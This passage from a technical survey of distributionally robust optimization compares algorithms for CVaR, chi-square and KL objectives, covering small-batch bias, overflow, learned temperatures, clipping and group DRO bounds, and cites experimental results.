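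| Stochastic descent on the dual | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$ | no guarantee |
| Plain batches | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^4)$ | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^3)$ | $\rho/\epsilon^4$ |
| Multilevel estimator | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ | $\rho/\epsilon^3$, with the interval search |
| Lower bound for any method | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ | $\rho/\epsilon^2$ |

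For CVaR with $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both 0.01, ERM needs on the order of $10^4$ gradient computations, the multilevel method $10^6$, and descent on the dual $10^8$. Plain batches need $10^{10}$, as many as computing the full gradient over a million examples at every step.

The factor $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable because only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the random examples carry information about the worst cases. The plain-batch figures are pessimistic because they assume nothing about smoothness. When the losses are smooth and have no jump at the CVaR cutoff, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds a form of momentum, can use the lower noise of large batches to take fewer steps. Plain batches then match the optimal rate for CVaR over a wide range of settings.

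For a fixed chi-square radius, the best method's rate is a factor of $1/\epsilon$ above the lower bound that Duchi and Namkoong proved. Levy and colleagues called the optimal rate an open question, and it still appears to be open. Their comparison shows that $\rho/\epsilon^3$ could be optimal only for models with many parameters, because another method needs on the order of $\rho^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ for a model with $d$ parameters, which is lower when $d$ is small.

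*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* improves the rate for datasets of moderate size. It repeatedly minimizes the objective within a tiny ball around the current model, where the worst-case weights barely change, so weights from one full pass need only small corrections. The total work is of order $N/\epsilon^{2/3}+1/\epsilon^2$ for any f-divergence ball. At $\rho=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is less than $\rho/\epsilon^3$ for datasets of up to about 46,000 examples. The work grows with $N$, so this result does not settle the question for large datasets. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* reaches $1/\epsilon^2$ for convex losses with KL balls, but not with chi-square balls.

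Two papers from 2026 give sharp results on how many training examples are needed under chi-square and related divergences. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) shows that about $(B/\epsilon)^2$ examples are necessary and sufficient to estimate a chi-square robust loss. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) determines how many are needed to learn a classifier with a low robust error rate. Neither result counts gradient computations, and an algorithm may have to compute many more gradients than it has examples.

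### How much the bias matters in training

Levy and colleagues ran two experiments, both with linear classifiers on fixed features from a pretrained network. The first dataset combines 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and its features come from a network trained only on handwritten digits. The hardest subgroup is usually the typed nines. The second dataset is ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and features from a ResNet-50.

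The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to get within 2% of the best robust training loss. The last column compares full-batch training with the best batch size.

| Data and objective | Batch of 50 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 5,000 | All the data | Extra work for full batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR, $\alpha=0.02$ | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 | 9.0 times |
| Digits, radius $\rho=1$ | never | 74 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 times |
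| Digits, penalty $\lambda=0.05$ | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 | 16.2 times |
| ImageNet, CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 | 27 times |
| ImageNet, radius $\rho=1$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 32 times |
| ImageNet, penalty $\lambda=0.4$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 36 times |

For most objectives, the bias made little difference with batches larger than about ten. The exception was the fixed radius on digits, where a batch of 50 never came within 2%. The results were otherwise much better than the bounds predict. At $\alpha=0.02$, for example, a batch of ten contains on average only 0.2 examples from the worst 2%. Its CVaR is its largest loss, as it would be for any $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less.

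To find the reason, Levy and colleagues measured the bias of the loss directly. It was large for small batches, as expected from the theory, and in all but one of their comparisons it fell like $1/n$. Yet the models trained on small batches were nearly optimal for the true objective. One possible explanation is that the bias is about the same for every model. A constant error in the loss has no gradient, so it would not move the minimum. They did not test this explanation further.

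The best step size for the model grew in proportion to the batch size, up to batches of about 5,000. For CVaR on ImageNet, it rose from 0.0001 for batches of ten to 0.05 for batches of 5,000. This is why the number of passes over the data hardly changes between batches of 50 and 5,000. Raising the batch size without raising the step size would lose the benefit of larger batches. With the penalty on ImageNet, training took 850 minutes with batches of ten, 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full batch.

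The multilevel estimator is optimal in theory but did worse than plain batches in the experiments. Its noise slowed it so much that it failed to get within 2% in the time allowed on either dataset, though it did not settle at a biased value. The experiments also met the conditions under which plain batches are near-optimal, so the estimator had little bias to remove.

Levy and colleagues also compared two older methods. Stochastic descent on the CVaR and penalized duals performed as well as plain batches for small uncertainty sets but worse for larger ones, and its step size for $\eta$ hardly mattered. The primal–dual method did better than plain batches on digits and much worse on ImageNet. Its noise depends on the sum of the squared losses over the dataset, which is small when the model fits nearly every example. Fewer than 100 digits stayed misclassified, compared with more than 100,000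 ImageNet photographs.

The primal–dual method was also much harder to tune. The best step size for the adversary's weights, $s_q$, was 0.003 for CVaR on digits and $3\times10^{-11}$ for the chi-square radius on ImageNet. When $s_q$ is too large, training usually converges smoothly to a poor model, so the common practice of lowering a step size until training stops diverging does not work.

The gains in reliability were modest. On digits, DRO lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with little change in average performance, but it barely improved the subgroup's accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and their accuracy rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

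The gains appeared mainly in the logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, so DRO is most likely to help when a model's probabilities matter as well as its answers. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that applying f-divergence DRO to the error rate leads to the same classifier as ERM. Training does not require subgroup labels, but Levy and colleagues used them on validation data to choose the size of the uncertainty set.

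Precise optimization mattered less for generalization than one might expect from the convergence rates. For CVaR on digits, the models generalized best after fewer than 50 passes over the data, but needed at least 115 to get within 2% of the best training loss.

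## 2020 to 2026: the KL objective and its temperature

Levy and colleagues ran their training experiments with CVaR and chi-square sets. A KL penalty with a fixed multiplier gives a simpler objective, whose dual form leaves only a minimization over $\theta$ of

$$F(\theta)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell(\theta)/\lambda}\big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is a *log-sum-exp*, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In this formula $\lambda$ goes by the name *temperature*, which comes from statistical mechanics. A high temperature spreads the weight almost evenly over the examples, and a low one concentrates it on the hardest. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5:

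| Temperature $\lambda$ | Weight on the loss of 5 | KL divergence of the weights | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 0.08 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.46 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.08 | 3.69 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 1.37 | 4.31 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 1.39 | 4.93 |

Below a temperature of about 1, the gradient is nearly that of a single example.

### Overflow

At $\lambda=0.05$ the largest exponential in the example is $e^{100}$, about $2.7\times10^{43}$. This exceeds the 32-bit maximum of about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the computer returns infinity and training breaks down. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* that at a temperature of 0.01, a value of 0.89 is enough to overflow 32-bit arithmetic and 7.1 is enough to overflow 64-bit.

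The standard fix is to subtract the largest loss $m$ before exponentiating and add it back afterwards:

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]=m+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(\ell-m)/\lambda}\big].$$

No exponent is now above zero. In the example the exponents are $-100$, $-80$, $-60$ and 0, the average of the exponentials is 0.25, and the objective is $5+0.05\log0.25=4.93$. This works whenever all the losses are available at once. It is less convenient for an algorithm that combines exponentials from many batches, because each batch has a different maximum. Such an algorithm has to use one shift for all batches or store the logarithm of its running total.

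### Estimating the inner average

Subtracting the maximum does nothing about the bias of small batches. The gradient of the objective is a ratio of two averages:

$$\nabla F=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\,\nabla\ell\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]}.$$

A batch gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio of these estimates is biased. At $\lambda=2$, the example with loss 5 should get 69% of the weight. If training draws pairs of different examples and computes the ratio within each pair, that example gets only 44% on average.

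The only thing missing from the batch is the denominator, a single number. In the example it is 4.39 at $\lambda=2$. If we knew it, we could draw one example at a time, multiply its gradient by $e^{\ell/\lambda}/4.39$, and get the right gradient on average. The denominator also changes slowly, because the model changes only a little at each step, so an algorithm can keep a running estimate $s$:

$$s\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,s+\beta\,e^{\ell/\lambda},$$

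where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $s$ is correct, $\beta=0.1$, and the next draw is the loss of 5. Then $s$ rises to 5.17 and the example's gradient gets a weight of 2.36. The correct weight is 2.78, and a batch of one on its own would give 1.

This is a *compositional* method, meaning one that minimizes a nonlinear function of an average. Qi, Guo and colleagues applied the idea to KL-penalized DRO in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). Their algorithm, COVER, keeps running estimates of both the numerator and the denominator. The older terms in a running average were computed with an earlier model. To correct for this, COVER evaluates each new example at both the old and the new parameters, and shifts the stored estimate by the difference before mixing in the new value. This takes two gradient computations per example, but it makes the estimates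 accurate enough that COVER never needs a large batch.

For non-convex losses, COVER reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^3$ gradient computations, the best possible rate for smooth non-convex problems up to a logarithm. RECOVER, a version that restarts with smaller step sizes, gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after about $1/(\mu\epsilon)$ computations if the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, a point with a small gradient also has a nearly minimal loss, and $\mu$ measures how tightly the two are linked. Qi and colleagues prove that a version of the condition holds for wide ReLU networks with the squared loss, but only very close to the random starting point.

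The constants hidden in these rates can be very large. The proof assumes that losses lie between 0 and some $\ell_{\max}$ and subtracts $\ell_{\max}$ from all of them. The inner average can then be as small as $e^{-\ell_{\max}/\lambda}$, where the slope of $\lambda\log s$ is $\lambda e^{\ell_{\max}/\lambda}$. For losses up to 5, this slope is about 14 at $\lambda=5$ and about 11,000 at $\lambda=0.5$. If each loss has gradient at most $G$ and curvature at most $L$, the curvature of $F$ itself is at most $L+G^2/\lambda$, with no exponential factor. The factor enters the rates because the analysis treats the logarithm and the exponentials separately.

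### What a fixed temperature achieved

Qi and colleagues compared RECOVER with five other algorithms for the same objective at $\lambda=5$, using four image sets with unequal class sizes. RECOVER ran fastest on three of them. On the smallest, with 3,000 images, a primal–dual method was about as fast. Updating one weight per image slowed the primal–dual methods on the larger sets. On the largest, with 265,213 photographs of 1,010 species, RECOVER saved days of training.

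The gains over ERM were smaller. DRO had higher test accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, in which the small classes were between 2% and 20% of the size of the large ones. Its accuracy ranged from 1.3 points below ERM's to 4.3 points above. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layers of pretrained networks on two datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 42.3% with DRO and 41.3% with ordinary cross-entropy, and on Places-LT it was 28.8% with DRO and 27.5% with cross-entropy.

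These temperatures are mild, since at $\lambda=5$ an example with a loss of 5 weighs only 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of zero. Temperature seems to matter as much as the choice between DRO and ERM. In a later test by some of the same researchers, RECOVER scored 42.7% on ImageNet-LT and ERM 43.4%, although the network and the layers they trained were the same. The 2020 search covered temperatures of 1, 5 and 10, and the later one 1, 50 and 100.

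### Learning the temperature from a radius

Qi and colleagues had left open how to handle a KL radius without storing a weight for every example. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, the source of that later test, gave a method in 2022. It minimizes $F+\lambda\rho$, the dual of the constrained form, over both the model and $\lambda$. In the table above, the weights at $\lambda=2$ have a divergence of 0.46. If the radius is 1, gradient descent therefore lowers $\lambda$ from there until the divergence reaches 1, slightly above $\lambda=1$.

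The method confines $\lambda$ to an interval from $\lambda_0$, the strength of a small extra KL penalty, to $\lambda_0+C/\rho$, where $C$ is the largest possible loss. The basic algorithm, SCDRO, repeats these steps:

1. Draw an example and update the running estimate $s$ of the average exponential.
2. Use $s$ as the denominator to estimate the gradients for the model and for $\lambda$.
3. Mix both estimates into running averages.
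4. Move the model and $\lambda$ along these averages, and return $\lambda$ to its allowed interval if it has left it.

SCDRO needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ gradient computations for non-convex losses. An accelerated version, which uses the same two-point correction as COVER, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$. Neither count depends on dataset size.

The guarantees assume smooth losses bounded by $C$, and their constants contain factors such as $e^{2C/\lambda_0}$. The experiments set $\lambda_0=0.001$, so for losses up to 5 that factor is $e^{10{,}000}$. The guarantees are therefore too weak to explain why the algorithm works at this setting.

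SCDRO reached 43.7% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, against 43.4% for ERM, and 65.6% on a set of 437,000 photographs of 8,142 species, against 64.4%. The differences were larger between optimizers for the same KL-constrained objective. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, raising the radius from 0.01 to 1 lowered the accuracy of a primal–dual method from 57.3% to 48.7%, and that of plain batches from 57.6% to 52.4%. SCDRO stayed between 57.6% and 58.3% throughout. This makes the radius easier to choose, but it is also a little odd, since a hundredfold larger radius ought to change the trained model. One possible explanation is that the learned temperature did not move far enough during training for the larger radius to have much effect.

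### Chi-square has polynomial guarantees

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the exponential constants by choosing other divergences. They use the Cressie–Read family, which has a parameter $k$. Chi-square is $k=2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. They cover values of $k$ above 1 and up to 2. In the dual, an example above the threshold contributes a term proportional to

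$$\frac{(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}}{\lambda^{k_*-1}},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

so the exponential of the KL dual becomes a power. They too impose a floor $\lambda_0$ on the multiplier, and prove that it changes the robust loss by at most $2\lambda_0\rho$. For chi-square, the bound on the objective's curvature in the two multipliers grows like $1/\lambda_0^3$ as the floor drops.

Their algorithm uses the dual's convexity in $\lambda$ and $\eta$, which holds even when the losses are not convex in $\theta$. It alternates an ordinary stochastic gradient step for the model with a *Frank–Wolfe* step for the multipliers, which finds the corner of the allowed rectangle that is best according to the current gradient and moves part of the way toward it. Because of the convexity, the same calculation also bounds how far the multipliers are from optimal, apart from sampling error.

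The preprint's rate is of order $1/\epsilon^{3k_*+5}$ gradient computations. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues attribute that rate to an older method and claim a better one for their own. For chi-square, $k_*=2$ and the exponent is 11, which is polynomial but impractical at any useful accuracy. At $k=1.1$ the exponent is 38, and it grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1, the KL case. This is consistent with the exponential constants of the 2022 method.

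### Safe KL: capping the exponential

Gladin and colleagues change the KL divergence itself so that no weight can become very large. Their *Safe KL* divergence has a parameter that they write as $\rho$. Since $\rho$ is the radius here, call it $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. The penalized dual becomes

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{\omega}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+\omega\,e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

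and the relative weight of an example is

$$r=\frac{e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}}{1+\omega\,e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}}<\frac1\omega .$$

The average is now outside the logarithm, so small batches give unbiased gradients for both $\theta$ and $\eta$. Overflow is also no longer a problem, because $\log(1+e^x)$, known as *softplus*, is almost equal to $x$ when $x$ is large, so standard software evaluates it there without computing the exponential.

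The approximation introduces an error. At $\lambda=2$ and $\omega=0.1$, the weights on the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 are 0.28, 0.45, 0.71 and 2.56, where KL gives 0.23, 0.38, 0.62 and 2.78. The objective is 2.74 instead of 2.96. For small $\omega$, the error in the objective is at most $\lambda\omega$ times the largest weight that KL would assign. That weight can be as large as the number of examples, so a strong adversary on a large dataset needs a tiny $\omega$ to stay close to KL. If the temperature goes to zero with $\omega$ fixed, the objective approaches CVaR at level $\omega$, whose weights have the same cap.

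A small $\omega$ makes the gradients noisier. For convex losses, Gladin and colleagues bound the error after $T$ steps by a term of order $1/(\omega\sqrt T)$ plus a term proportional to $\omega$. Balancing the two terms requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach error $\epsilon$. The 2022 method needs only on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, but the constants in their bound depend on how uneven the KL weights are and do not directly include an exponential of the largest loss.

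The first test was linear regression on 20,640 California housing records. The baseline computed the KL weights within each batch. The two methods performed about equally well with batches of 1,000, and Safe KL was usually better with smaller ones. The middle value of $\omega$, 0.001, was the best compromise, since the approximation was noticeably off at 0.1 and training was slow at 0.00001.

A second test predicted incomes from census data, with training data mostly from California and test data mostly from Mississippi. At $\omega=0.1$, the root-mean-square error for the worst-served racial group fell from 75,800 to 74,700 dollars. The setting with the lowest robust loss did not have the lowest prediction error. Its error over the whole test set was slightly higher than the baseline's, though the gap was well within the variation between runs.

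The overflow problem was clearest in an experiment on handwritten digits, in which the adversary could move images and also discount outliers. The dual is again a log-sum-exp. An earlier method dropped the logarithm and minimized the average exponential, which has the same minimizer and unbiased but very noisy gradients. That method diverged in the first pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.001, so it had to use 0.0001. Safe KL trained steadily at 0.01 and reached a lower robust loss. When 85% of the labels were wrong, Safe KL raised accuracy on the hardest digit from 3% to 7%, but overall accuracy fell from 41% to 34%.

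### Why the dual loss is not smooth

Convergence proofs for gradient descent usually assume *smoothness*, which means that the gradient changes by at most a fixed amount $L$ per unit of distance, so a step size of $1/L$ is small enough everywhere. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the dual form can violate this assumption even if every individual loss satisfies it. In their example, the loss has a curvature of at most 8, but the chi-square dual grows like the fourth power of the parameter, so its curvature is unbounded. The variance of its stochastic gradient is also unbounded.

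The cause is the threshold $\eta$. For the chi-square divergence with the factor one half, $\lambda=2$, and losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the best threshold is 2 and the weights average 1. If a bad update raises all four losses by 20 while $\eta$ stays at 2, the weights become 10, 10.5, 11 and 12.5, which average 11. The next gradient for the model is then about eleven times too large, and a plain gradient step may raise the losses again.

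The same calculation suggests a repair. If $J$ is the dual objective, its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is one minus the average weight, or $-10$ in this example. Large weights, which cause the high curvature, thus always come with a large gradient. In formulas, the curvature in $\theta$ is at most

$$L\Big(1+\Big|\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta}\Big|\Big)+\frac{MG^2}{\lambda},$$

where $L$ and $G$ bound the curvature and gradient of the individual losses, and $M$ bounds the curvature of the conjugate $f^*$. This property, in which the curvature may grow but only as fast as the gradient, is *generalized smoothness*.

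The step size must then shrink as the gradient grows. *Gradient clipping* uses the normal step size when the gradient is short and limits the step's length when the gradient is long. In the example, the model would move no farther than the limit, and $\eta$ would have time to adjust to the higher losses. Jin and colleagues instead use *normalization*, which gives every step the same length. They first average the gradients over recent steps, because the direction of a single noisy gradient is unreliable. They also rescale $\eta$ so that a small joint gradient in $\theta$ and $\eta$ guarantees a small gradient of the true robust loss.

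This needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ gradient computations, the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex problems, and the losses may be unbounded. The result holds for a fixed $\lambda$, and it does not remove the difficulty near $\lambda=0$ that makes gradient descent fail when the radius is fixed.

The result also excludes KL, because its proof requires the conjugate to have bounded curvature, and KL's conjugate is an exponential, whose curvature is unbounded. Chi-square meets this requirement, and so does a smoothed CVaR that Jin and colleagues propose, whose conjugate also has a bounded slope. They prove that plain stochastic gradient descent is enough when both the slope and the curvature are bounded, as they are for Safe KL's conjugate.

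### From tracking the threshold to clipping

Instead of clipping, an algorithm can keep $\eta$ close to its best value throughout training, so that the weights never become too large. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (Yang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for models with several tasks, each with its own worst-case distribution and threshold. The algorithms also adjust the task weights used to combine the gradients, so that progress on one task does not worsen performance on another.

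The first algorithm runs an inner loop of stochastic gradient descent on the thresholds before every model update. The proof requires about $1/\epsilon^4$ model updates with about $1/\epsilon^4$ inner steps each, or $1/\epsilon^8$ samples in total. The second algorithm takes one step for the thresholds, then one for the model, and clips both. It also applies the clipping factors to the update of the task weights, which would otherwise depend on the square of an unbounded gradient. It needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates with batches of about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, or $1/\epsilon^4$ samples. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the first algorithm needs 100 million samples and the second needs 10,000.

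The gap is smaller in practice. Finding a threshold is a convex problem in one variable, and Yang and colleagues report that the number of inner steps hardly affected convergence. Clipping still gave better models. On a set of celebrity photographs with unbalanced labels, balanced accuracy was 89.6% with clipping, 88.0% with the inner loop, and 88.5% for the best of six earlier methods. On images of two overlapping digits with a small adversarial perturbation, the figures were 66.0% with clipping, 57.7% with the inner loop, and 61.7% for the best earlier method.

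All methods in both tests trained on the chi-square dual, so the results compare optimizers and don't show whether the robust objective beats ERM. Clipping also had the highest accuracy on unperturbed digits, which suggests that it simply optimized the model better.

### One temperature for each prediction

The methods described so far use one temperature for the whole dataset. In *To Cool or not to Cool?*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2024) learn a separate temperature for each prediction of a large model. Their adversary reweights the candidate answers to one question instead of the training examples.

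A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. Let $a_k$ be the score of token $k$ and $a_+$ the score of the correct one. Treat $a_k-a_+$ as the loss for candidate $k$. The KL-constrained worst case over the $K$ candidates is

$$\min_{\tau\ge\tau_0}\Big\{\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e^{(a_k-a_+)/\tau}\Big)+\tau\rho\Big\}.$$

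At $\tau=1$ this is the usual cross-entropy loss plus a constant, so ordinary language-model training already contains a KL adversary at a fixed temperature. Learning $\tau$ means learning the multiplier on the KL constraint, shifted up by $\tau_0$.

The best $\tau$ differs from one prediction to the next. An earlier method for matching images with captions stored a temperature for every image and every caption. This uses more memory as the dataset grows, each temperature gets few updates, and the stored values may overfit and don't help with new inputs. Qiu and colleagues instead train a small network, TempNet, to compute the temperature from the large model's output. The large model can stay frozen. Training TempNet took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, an open language model, and 11.4 hours for the 70-billion-parameter version.

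They tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected rate rose from 5.35% to 5.74% for the smallest LLaMA 2 model, from 8.43% to 8.58% for the middle one, and from 14.69% to 15.83% for the largest. The gains are small, and the baseline figures come from the public leaderboard, not from a new run under the same conditions.

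When the constraint is active, the best $\tau$ makes the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the uniform distribution exactly $\rho$. Every prediction then has the same entropy, or overall uncertainty, whether the question has one right answer or many. This does not quite match the argument by Qiu and colleagues that creative prompts should get high temperatures and factual ones low temperatures. TempNet, a small network, only approximates the best temperatures, so its predictions need not all have the same entropy. Its ability to distinguish creative prompts from factual ones may therefore come partly from how the network generalizes and not from the robust objective.

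## 2022 to 2026: faster and steadier updates for the model and its adversary

The KL methods fold the adversary's weights into a running average or one or two multipliers. Primal–dual methods keep the weights and update them along with the model, and the two players may then never settle. The simplest example is

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy,$$

whose only saddle point is $x=y=0$. When $x$ is positive, $y$ gains by rising. A positive $y$ pushes $x$ down through zero, and a negative $x$ then pushes $y$ down, so the players chase each other around the saddle point.

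If both players move at the same time with step size $s$, each step is perpendicular to the line from the saddle point and multiplies the distance from that point by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $s=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ in 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

### What stops the cycling

The table shows how far the players are from the saddle point after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from $x=1$, $y=0$.

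| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| The players take turns | about 1 |
| Both move at once, and the algorithm returns the average of all its positions | 0.26 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Both move at once, with a penalty of $y^2/2$ on the adversary | 0.008 |

When the players take turns, the second responds to the first's new position. This keeps the distance bounded but does not shrink it. In DRO, taking turns requires no extra computation, because the weights only multiply losses and gradients that have already been computed. The 2019 group DRO algorithm takes turns this way.

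*Averaging* works because each step changes $y$ by $s$ times $x$, so the $x$ values sum to the total change in $y$ divided by $s$. After $T$ steps, the average position is therefore (net movement)$/(sT)$ from the saddle point. With $s=1/\sqrt T$, the spiral never grows by more than a factor of 1.65, so the average is within $2.65/\sqrt T$ of the saddle point, although the players themselves are still circling it.

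*Extrapolation* removes the rotation. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original position. Each player therefore responds to the opponent's predicted position, and the distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-s^2+s^4}$ per step. The optimistic gradient method gets nearly the same effect with one gradient per step, by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

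A *strongly concave penalty* on the adversary, such as $-\tfrac{\nu}{2}y^2$, pulls $y$ toward zero at every step. It turns the outward spiral inward only if $\nu$ is larger than the step size $s$. With $\nu=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the players still spiral outward. In DRO, a chi-square or KL penalty can serve this purpose, but it usually also moves the saddle point, so the trainer solves the penalized problem instead of the original one.

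### The average model and the last model

The convergence proofs for group DRO and the 2016 bandit method apply to the average of all the models visited in training. They need convex losses, because only convexity guarantees that the average model's loss is at most the average of the models' losses.

Practitioners usually keep the last model from training. Averaging neural networks whose parameters are far apart can fail badly. Suppose a network computes $abx$ from an input $x$, and the correct output is $x$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ are both perfect, but their average, $a=b=0$, always outputs zero. The standard theorems are about the average, so they don't cover the model that practitioners keep. In the cycling game, the last position can be far worse than the average.

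The penalized methods described below do have guarantees for the last model, but only for convex losses with an added $\ell_2$ penalty.

### Fewer samples for many groups

The 2019 error bound for group DRO is proportional to the number of groups $m$. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) reduces this factor to about $\sqrt m$ by changing how the algorithm draws groups.

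The 2019 algorithm draws every group equally often and pays for it with estimates scaled up by a factor of $m$. Soma and colleagues instead draw each group with probability equal to its weight, as Namkoong and Duchi did with single examples. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $q_g$, and then an example from that group.
2. Move the model along the ordinary gradient of the example's loss $\ell$.
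3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{s_q\ell/q_g}$, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

The model's gradient never needs a correction factor, so its noise does not depend on $m$, but the adversary's noise does, just as it depended on the number of examples in the 2016 bandit method. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, the average of the adversary's squared loss estimate, weighted by the $q_g$, is at most $mM^2$.

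After $T$ rounds, their bound on the expected error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(G^2D^2+2M^2m\log m)}{T}},$$

where $G$ bounds the gradient and $D$ is the diameter of the parameter range. With these constants equal to 1, 64 groups and a million rounds, the bound is 0.033. The 2019 bound was 0.92.

A second version removes the factor $\log m$ by replacing the entropy in the mirror step with a Tsallis entropy, which is built from the square roots of the weights. This increases the distance the weights have to travel from order $\log m$ to order $\sqrt m$, but reduces the noise from order $m$ to order $\sqrt m$. The error depends on the product of distance and noise, which falls from order $m\log m$ to order $m$.

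### Why no algorithm can do better

Soma and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $(G^2D^2+M^2m)/\epsilon^2$ samples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-group loss. The term that depends on $m$ comes from a problem with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The average loss is $\tfrac12+\delta(1-\theta)$ in each of the first $m-1$ groups and $\tfrac12+\delta\theta$ in the last group, where the $\tfrac12$ comes from a coin toss included in every observed loss. The worst-group loss is smallest at $\theta=\tfrac12$.

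Now suppose that one of the first $m-1$ groups has a slightly biased coin, which raises its average loss by $\delta$. The best choice moves to $\theta=1$. Every value of $\theta$ is at least $\delta/4$ worse than the best in one of the two situations, so a good algorithm must distinguish them. Detecting a bias of $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tosses of that coin. Any of these groups could have the biased coin, so the algorithm needs that many tosses from each.

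### A gap in the proof, and its repair

The lower bound still holds, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, found a gap in the proof of the upper bound. That proof compares the final model with a group weighting fixed in advance, but the worst group for the final model depends on which examples the algorithm drew.

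Suppose, for example, that half of training runs end with a model that is 0.1 too high on group A and 0.1 too low on group B, and the other half end with the reverse. Averaged over runs, each group's error is zero, but in every run the worst group is 0.1 too high.

Zhang and colleagues fix this in two ways. The simpler method draws one example from every group in each round. The other draws one example per round and gives the adversary a deliberately biased estimate, $(1-\ell)/(q_g+\gamma)$, for losses between 0 and 1. The small constant $\gamma$ keeps the estimate from becoming huge when $q_g$ is tiny. Both methods need on the order of $m\log m/\epsilon^2$ samples, which matches the lower bound up to the logarithm. For 64 groups and a million rounds, with the other constants equal to 1, the bound for the single-example method is about 0.07, twice the 2022 figure but far below 0.92. Zhang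 and colleagues also give versions that don't need the number of rounds in advance, with a guarantee weaker by a factor of order $\log t$ after $t$ rounds. These guarantees also apply to averaged models.

Soma and colleagues ran their experiments with linear classifiers and reported the average model. On the Adult census data, with six groups defined by race and gender, both of their algorithms converged faster than the 2019 algorithm. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the gap widened with the number of groups. They had to replace the basic adversary update with a more stable variant because the basic update's results varied too much between runs. A shrinking step size for the model and a constant one for the adversary worked best.

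When groups differ in size, an algorithm that draws equally from all of them soon runs out of examples from the smallest. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods draws a larger batch from each larger group in every round, and uses a form of extrapolation that benefits from the lower noise. If the smallest group has $n_{\min}$ examples, the error for a group with $n_i$ examples is of order $(1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_i})\log m$. In the celebrity photographs used for group DRO, $n_{\min}$ is 1,387 and $n_{\min}^2$ is about 1.9 million, more than the size of the whole dataset, so $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ is the larger term for every group. If the losses were convex, the error for each group would therefore fall at nearly the rate achievable by training on that group alone.

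### Storing losses, weights and gradients

An adversary with one weight per example needs all $N$ losses. The batch and multilevel methods of 2020 draw new examples at each step and discard earlier results. But training usually returns to the same examples many times, so an algorithm can store those results and correct them.

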